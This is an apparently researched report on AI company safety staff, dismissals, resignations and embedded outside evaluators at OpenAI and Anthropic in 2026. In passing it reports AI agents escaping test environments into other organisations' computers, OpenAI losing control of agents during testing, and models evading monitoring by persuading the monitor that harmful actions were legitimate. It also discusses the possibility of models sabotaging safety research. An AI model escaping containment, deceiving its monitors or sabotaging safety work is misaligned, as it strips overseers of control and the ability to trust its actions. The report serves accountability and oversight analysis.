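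OpenAI had pledged to label the advertisements clearly and keep conversations private from advertisers, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* Hitzig was predicting what the company would do later, so nothing OpenAI had done by February, including this pledge, could prove her right or wrong.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from one launch to the next left OpenAI too little room for care. A week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it kept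 strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's account deserves weight because he saw many launches from the inside. But his judgement about OpenAI's culture is hard to check, and the company's reply is just as general. He and Hitzig both criticised OpenAI in national publications soon after leaving. Under the company's old exit agreements, doing so could have cost them their vested equity.

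### Review of research at OpenAI

Several people have complained that OpenAI discourages research that might embarrass it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish work on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Brundage gave the limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's policies.

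Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* has the most detailed description, from a former employee who stayed anonymous for fear of professional retaliation. He remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Transformer's main funder also pays for safety research at non-profits outside the companies, so the publication is not entirely neutral.

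The former employee also said that people avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. This is harder to detect than a rejected paper, because an AI researcher who drops an idea before running the experiment never writes a paper. David Kern, by contrast, had finished a report on lung disease when his hospital told him not to present it.

In December 2025, Wired reported a similar complaint from OpenAI's economic research team. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that autumn, told colleagues that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy for the company. OpenAI disputed this and said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

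These people worked on different subjects and left at different times, which makes their complaints more credible. But an internal instruction to soften a paper has become public only at Google, so the extent of the problem at OpenAI remains unclear. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many papers its reviewers block or delay, and why.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its Superalignment team, over his handling of confidential information. He said he had shown outside researchers a planning document after removing what he thought was sensitive. He believed he was really fired for a memo to the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI said that raising those concerns had not led to his departure.

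At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and explained separately on social media what OpenAI had told them.

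| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

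The three also denied leaking information to the press about a new model that would be harder to monitor. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", and Korbak said he received no details and nothing in writing.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, without giving specifics. OpenAI also claimed that all three broke the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).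 In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

Outsiders can confirm the dismissals, the researchers' roles and, from Wang's own account, that she opened an email she should not have seen, but they cannot yet confirm why OpenAI fired them. The company may have privacy or legal reasons to withhold its evidence, but it is asking the public to trust its own investigation. The researchers infer a hidden motive from the timing and from how little OpenAI told them. The written policies and their dates would be the clearest test, because OpenAI calls the rules clear while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing some of them. A French labour inspector could have asked for such evidence before a company doctor was dismissed.

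In the letter, the researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. The researchers also warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is plausible but difficult to measure.

The policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published in 2024 probably would not have resolved the dispute. Employees can use it to report suspected breaches of the law or company policy, openly or anonymously. It forbids retaliation for good-faith reports and leaves employees free to contact government agencies. But Korbak was working with METR, not reporting a breach, and METR is not a government agency. When a safety researcher's job includes talking to outsiders, the company can treat the same conversation as ordinary work or as mishandling information. Korbak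 and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. With such rules, employees would at least know in advance what they could be fired for.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Altman sat on this committee until September 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's risk thresholds.

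Most of the doctors in the medical cases had nobody with this kind of power to appeal to. Outsiders do not know whether the committee has ever used it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025, citing confidentiality. The committee also depends on what others tell it, so a tester's doubts may reach it only as a sentence in a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. Unlike the French rule on written replies to company doctors, the framework does not require the company to answer a tester who disagreed.

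*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

### A comparison of four companies

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looks for a common pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He defines "ethics suppression" as occurring when a company's formal ethical oversight makes little practical difference to its decisions. Using company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, he assessed each company's ethics structures and their authority, the competitive pressure it faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the outcome. He concludes that all four companies had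 visible ethics programmes but that competition tended to weaken the programmes' influence.

The idea is useful because it focuses on whether a company's safety committee can change a decision, rather than on whether the company has one. But the study uses only public documents, which Frimpong acknowledges do not reveal confidential discussions. Resignations make the news, but a committee that quietly persuaded executives to delay a model would leave no public trace. Frimpong also did all the coding himself, so nobody checked whether another reader would have reached the same judgements.

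Another problem is that Frimpong deliberately picked firms with both strong competitive pressure and documented controversies, so he had no company without them for comparison. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but concluded that its oversight was also at risk. If conflict at Google and the relative lack of it at Microsoft both support the theory, it is hard to see what public evidence would count against it. He also describes Gebru's departure as a dismissal without mentioning Google's account.

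Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, and a lawsuit may produce some. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company put growth before safety and broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which is how the public learned what Johns-Manville's executives had written about asbestos.

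## Anthropic staff who warned the public in 2026

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, told the public that AI might kill everyone, and they appear to have kept their jobs. They were responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. A month later, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it presents itself as the more careful company. Some of its staff believe it protects the public by staying ahead of less careful rivals. If they are right, loyalty to Anthropic and loyalty to the public mostly require the same actions.

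### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

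Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He also wrote that executives expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. According to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

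In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon predicted that Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, arguing that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He said he had not seen it do so. His charge is therefore closer to Zoë Hitzig's prediction about advertising at OpenAI than to David Robinson's account of launches he had worked on.

He also had little time to observe the company. He told Axios he had been there for four months, two months short of when his shares would have started to vest. paddo cites another report that he joined only in July. He gave up those shares by leaving early, so he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

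Some critics doubted that Coxon had changed his mind at work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company and that a network of allies helped him plan the publicity. The Wall Street Journal did publish an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. People who resign in protest often arrange press coverage in advance, which does not make their claims false. But if Coxon already held these views when he was hired, outsiders can infer less from his resignation about what he saw inside.

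### The colleagues who stayed

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X within a day that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

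The 10 percent figure is a personal estimate about AI in general rather than any particular Claude model. It is also not unusual in the field. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is more informative, because he runs the work and would know whether a plan exists.

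*Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a post by Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems and said he was writing in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought they carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. Researchers have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but none that reliably align them. The plan, so far as there is one, is to make today's systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors.

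Anthropic does not seem to have punished either man. This is consistent with its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and with what the men said. Both described beliefs that were common at the company, and neither revealed a test result, criticised a planned release or disclosed a document. By contrast, OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired in October of mishandling sensitive information. Anthropic might treat one of its testers more harshly for posting that an unreleased model had got past a laboratory step in four runs out of twenty, but nobody seems to have tested this.

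By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar message, his post drew 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026). Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote, while Fortune points to a more receptive political climate. Another likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

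### The July letter

Marks said he had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. By September it had 1,386 signatories.

The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would keep going, so they asked the US government to help countries work together on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

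The demand was modest, because the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask any company to stop or delay anything now. They addressed the government rather than their employers, so an employee could sign without opposing her company's plans. That probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, but it makes the letter weak evidence that staff would resist their employers over a particular model.

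The companies responded more with actions than with a direct reply. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-outs, partly because of concerns like those in the letter. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, describes only a pause in some evaluations while the companies added monitoring and other safeguards. Neither pause lasted long enough to change the race much. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

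### Anthropic's response

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that took its title from the letter and in which he shared Coxon's worry about AI systems that improve themselves, including at Anthropic. The next day he said on CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

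Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised a possible ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought a private company should not make such decisions. Paddo reads Amodei's essay as leaving Anthropic to choose its own pace, with outside evaluators watching. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, in its documents for investors a month later, committed to the evaluators but treated the rest of pacing as a matter for the whole industry.

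Sceptics explain this agreement differently, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the dangers to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from new competitors, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Anthropic's investor documents count against the claim about valuations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the company closely, found that Anthropic mentioned the danger only briefly in the filing and tried to sound like a normal business. If it thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, it would have said more about it there. The filing also supports Coxon's complaint that AI companies use calmer language in public than in private.

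### The argument for staying in front

Coxon, Marks and Amodei all described the same argument that Anthropic's success is good for everyone, though only Coxon rejected it. According to this argument, somebody will build extremely powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and some of the other developers would build it less safely or abuse it. A careful company at the front can study the most advanced models, show that safeguards are practical and have a say in regulation, but it can do little of this if it falls behind.

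For an employee with dual loyalty, this makes the employer's success part of their duty to the public. Delaying a release may then harm the public as well as the company, so a tester who delays one is no longer choosing the public over the company.

Whether delaying a release for more testing makes the public safer depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful one wins and 10 percent if its rival does. The overall risk is then 7.5 percent. Three more months of testing would cut the careful company's figure to 4 percent. If the delay lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent, the overall risk falls to 7.3 percent, and the company's safety tester should ask for the three months. If its chance drops to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to 7.6 percent, and the delay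 leaves the public slightly worse off.

A five-point difference in the odds of winning reverses the result. An executive who wants to release the model can easily believe the larger figure, and the tester cannot check it. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

The example also holds the rival's risk fixed at 10 percent. A company with a strong competitor close behind may hurry and take less care. If the rival would cut its risk below 7.5 percent without that pressure, the public would be safer if the careful company dropped out of the race.

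Finally, the argument assumes that the careful company will stay careful. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Early in the year, Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War over how the military could use its models, and it accepted serious consequences rather than give way. Around the same time, it removed what Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* calls a core safety commitment. The Decoder reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned that February and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The company's release rules also allow for the rivals argument.

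Anthropic's plans make the assumption harder to accept. Mowshowitz reads the investor documents as making self-improving AI the core of the business, and says the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Coxon, Amodei and the July signatories named this same development as a main danger.

The argument may still be correct, and it can be a good reason to take a job at Anthropic. But it is a poor guide once the employee is there, because it can justify almost any decision that helps the company win. The 2002 working group on dual loyalty wanted an independent body to set any exceptions, and no such body has approved this exception. The argument also gives testers no reason to soften a finding, because a company can be more careful than its rivals only if its executives know what its testers have found.

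### Whether to work inside

Marks said he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will reduce the chance of extinction. People who share this view point to three advantages of working inside a company. Employees can study models months before release, which few outsiders can do apart from evaluators such as METR. They can also influence decisions that outsiders don't hear about in time, and raise early warnings that people will believe.

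The events of September are fairly good evidence for the last of these. Coxon was 27 and had only just joined Anthropic. His warning became much harder to dismiss when Hubinger agreed with it as head of alignment science, a position he held only because he had stayed at the company. The evidence of influence is weaker. Neither Hubinger nor Marks named a release that safety staff had stopped, though confidentiality could explain that.

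Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, advises people who fear extinction not to take jobs at the leading companies, even in safety. He thinks the work ends up helping the race, because safety research can make a model easier to sell and employing respected researchers makes a company look responsible. Coxon decided to leave the industry altogether. Mowshowitz takes a position between these, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires.

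The medical cases partly support both sides. Doctors who stayed in the CIA's interrogation programme to limit the harm also helped the Justice Department argue that the programme was legal. Benjamin Tucker worked with the police in Port Elizabeth for so long that he took their side. Sharma described something similar when he wrote that he had seen pressure to set aside values "within myself". On the other hand, only someone inside the prisons could have written Wendy Orr's affidavit.

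If everyone at Anthropic who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent resigned, the company would replace them with safety staff who worried less, and its risk reports would probably become more optimistic without anyone being dishonest. This gives safety researchers a reason to stay. That reason does not apply in the same way to Coxon, because losing worried people from a pretraining team reduces its ability to build the next model.

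Staying at the company is easier to defend if a researcher sets conditions for it. When she joins, she could write down which decisions would make her resign and show the list to a friend outside the company. Otherwise she may lower her standards a little with each release, as people do when all their colleagues are doing the same.

### Shares after the stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offering price of $83. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares that day.

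An employee with 100,000 shares would have held $8.3 million of stock at the offering price. After selling all she could, she would still have held nearly $7.5 million. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 5 percent, she would lose about $370,000 on paper. The stock holdings of Anthropic's safety staff are not public, so outsiders cannot say how typical these figures are.

Employees of an unlisted company seldom know the daily value of their shares. Now that Anthropic is listed, a tester can watch the price react to each launch. Selling more of their shares would reduce this conflict of interest for safety staff, and Anthropic could help by letting them sell earlier than others or by paying them mostly in cash. Hubinger and Marks made their statements about ten weeks before the listing. An employee who wrote the same things today could cost shareholders, including her colleagues,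 money within minutes.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An employee who puts the public first can therefore quote the company's charter, but neither she nor the public can enforce it, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance.

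The filing divides the company's shares into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
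| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors and had a right to elect three later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now choose most of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, unlike the executives, the founders and most of the staff.

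Even so, the founders' votes decide the remaining board seats and most other shareholder questions. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

If the founders need staff votes to overrule the trustees, worried employees could refuse to give them. Company doctors in the medical cases had no similar power. But the employees' own wealth depends on the share price, and the trustees might be trying to stop a profitable release.

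None of this helps an individual tester much day to day. The trust normally learns of a release after the executives have decided on it. Anthropic's anonymous internal channel is for suspected breaches of its safety policy, and Coxon, Hubinger and Marks would have had nothing to report there because none of them accused the company of breaching that policy. They said on X that they thought a company could follow its rules and still be taking a terrible risk.

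## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people who work for METR roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. Anthropic does not pay these evaluators and cannot promote or dismiss them, so they avoid some of the conflicts its own safety staff face. But Anthropic still decides whether to give them access, and it can remove evidence from what they publish.

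### METR's terms at Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his September essay on pacing AI development. Anthropic gave its reasons for using them in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their own conclusions.

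*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), describes the terms under which six METR evaluators work inside Anthropic. They have company hardware, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because METR also works with competitors and could leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for judging risk. The rest of METR's staff cannot see the six evaluators' work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

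METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, its incidents and how well its safeguards work, and Anthropic cannot block publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision about what belongs in them. METR can then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had. The asbestos companies that paid the Saranac Laboratories had the much stronger right to decide whether the results were published at all.

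Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. This could help a safety tester who gets a worrying result, because she can tell someone outside her chain of command without breaking a rule. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI partly because of how he communicated with METR.

### The comparison with bank examiners

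Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangers to the public early.

METR's access to Anthropic resembles a bank examiner's more closely than its powers do. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot turn her away. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order changes. However, METR can publish, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR's influence depends mostly on whether the public, investors and governments react to what it writes.

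Bank supervision also has weaknesses that AI companies could easily copy. In June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office repeated its concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, does not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Rotation is meant to prevent capture by the banks they oversee. The medical working group on dual loyalty recommended rotation for the same reason, and Benjamin Tucker's years with the Port Elizabeth police illustrate the risk. Examiners can also lose access, as in September, when the head of another federal regulator limited how many days they can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

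### Accenture and the four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Accenture, a large consulting firm. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

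Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet, and it pays Accenture directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also uses Anthropic's coding tool and helps other businesses adopt its models, according to the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026, *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*). If so, a damning report could cost Accenture its evaluation fees and make it harder to sell Claude to its clients. But the firm can supply far more people than a small non-profit, and its experience with business customers could help it notice problems that METR would miss.

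In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a start-up that studies how models work internally. OpenAI set out the main terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
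|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Narrower than METR's for now | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Narrower rights than METR's for now | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Categories set in advance, which Anthropic interprets | Depends on the level of access Anthropic grants | Confidential information |

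Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and must approve publication. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. METR, at the top level, has employee-like access and the same publication rights as evaluators at the middle level. 春夏冬 reports that all of Anthropic's other evaluators are still at an early stage.

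An agreed scope can seriously limit outside assessors, as it did the doctors on France's asbestos committee. An assessor at OpenAI who can examine only the company's monitoring software might do that well and never learn that the company had cut testing short to meet a release date.

A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds a problem a week before a launch and agrees to wait 30 days before publishing, the public won't read about it until more than three weeks after the model comes out.

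Both companies' arrangements are consistent with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says the pledge leaves each company to choose its evaluators and negotiate the terms. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

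### METR's reviews before the new access

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company, and its reviews were often blunt. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk by automating research, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show whether it could. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

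In May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Sixteen people is a very small sample. If Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had answered that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to about 17 percent of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The respondents also worked for the company whose risk they were helping to judge.

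METR published its next major review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. The reviewers had started under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR only changed some wording and improved the method of one experiment.

The review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It considered Anthropic's report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. For example, Anthropic's test of whether models could hide what they were doing missed some ways of getting past its monitoring, such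 as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later did in real incidents.

METR had also read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, which included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker, and some kinds of sabotage of safety research more likely, than the public version suggested. The redactions had therefore made the situation look somewhat safer than it was, whether or not anyone intended this. METR recommended publishing four of the redacted items.

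These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, even when Anthropic can veto the result. They are weaker evidence about whether Anthropic uses its veto, because a blocked review may leave no public trace. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked one.

### The redacted evidence in November

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by describing the redactions. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

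This is a better reason than avoiding bad publicity, the motive Brown University's committee attributed to Microfibres. If Anthropic has found a way to make its researchers much faster, publishing the method could speed up the race that worries Anthropic's own safety staff. But the same redaction also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. The six evaluators can judge this better, so METR's right to comment on redactions is valuable.

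METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing, whereas the sponsors of the Saranac research did not tell readers that any was missing.

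However, METR describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information in the assessment, which is broader than the fixed categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Either this assessment had its own terms or the categories are very wide.

The missing evidence matters more because both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had written about this problem in a personal capacity in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) argued that outsiders will usually have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to read the evidence and disagree on difficult scientific questions rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Cotra added that this would make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly evaluators. Cotra accepted that redactions would prevent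 full transparency, and in November redactions removed most of the evidence that outsiders would have needed.

Evaluators also lack settled methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

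### Who pays the evaluators

Donations from foundations and individuals provide most of METR's funding. According to its website, METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. The tokens are worth money, but METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, and could hardly test the models without them.

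Transluce has a looser rule. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Anthropic employees gave 32 percent of Transluce's 2025 revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees gave 6 percent. All of these donations were unrestricted, and the companies gave nothing. As of 3 November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, and it has promised to disclose any it does.

Donors who work in AI may well want strict evaluations, since many of them fear the technology. Still, Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving. Any who hold Anthropic shares would also have less to give if a report hurt the share price. Transluce discloses this conflict of interest but, as in the black lung cases, readers can't learn from the disclosure how far to discount the findings.

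### Gyges's case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) flatly answered no. Gyges wrote it in September, after Amodei's essay but before Anthropic published the terms.

Gyges's main objection is about personal relationships. It relies partly on METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

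The argument about money is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient once funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and more recently paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

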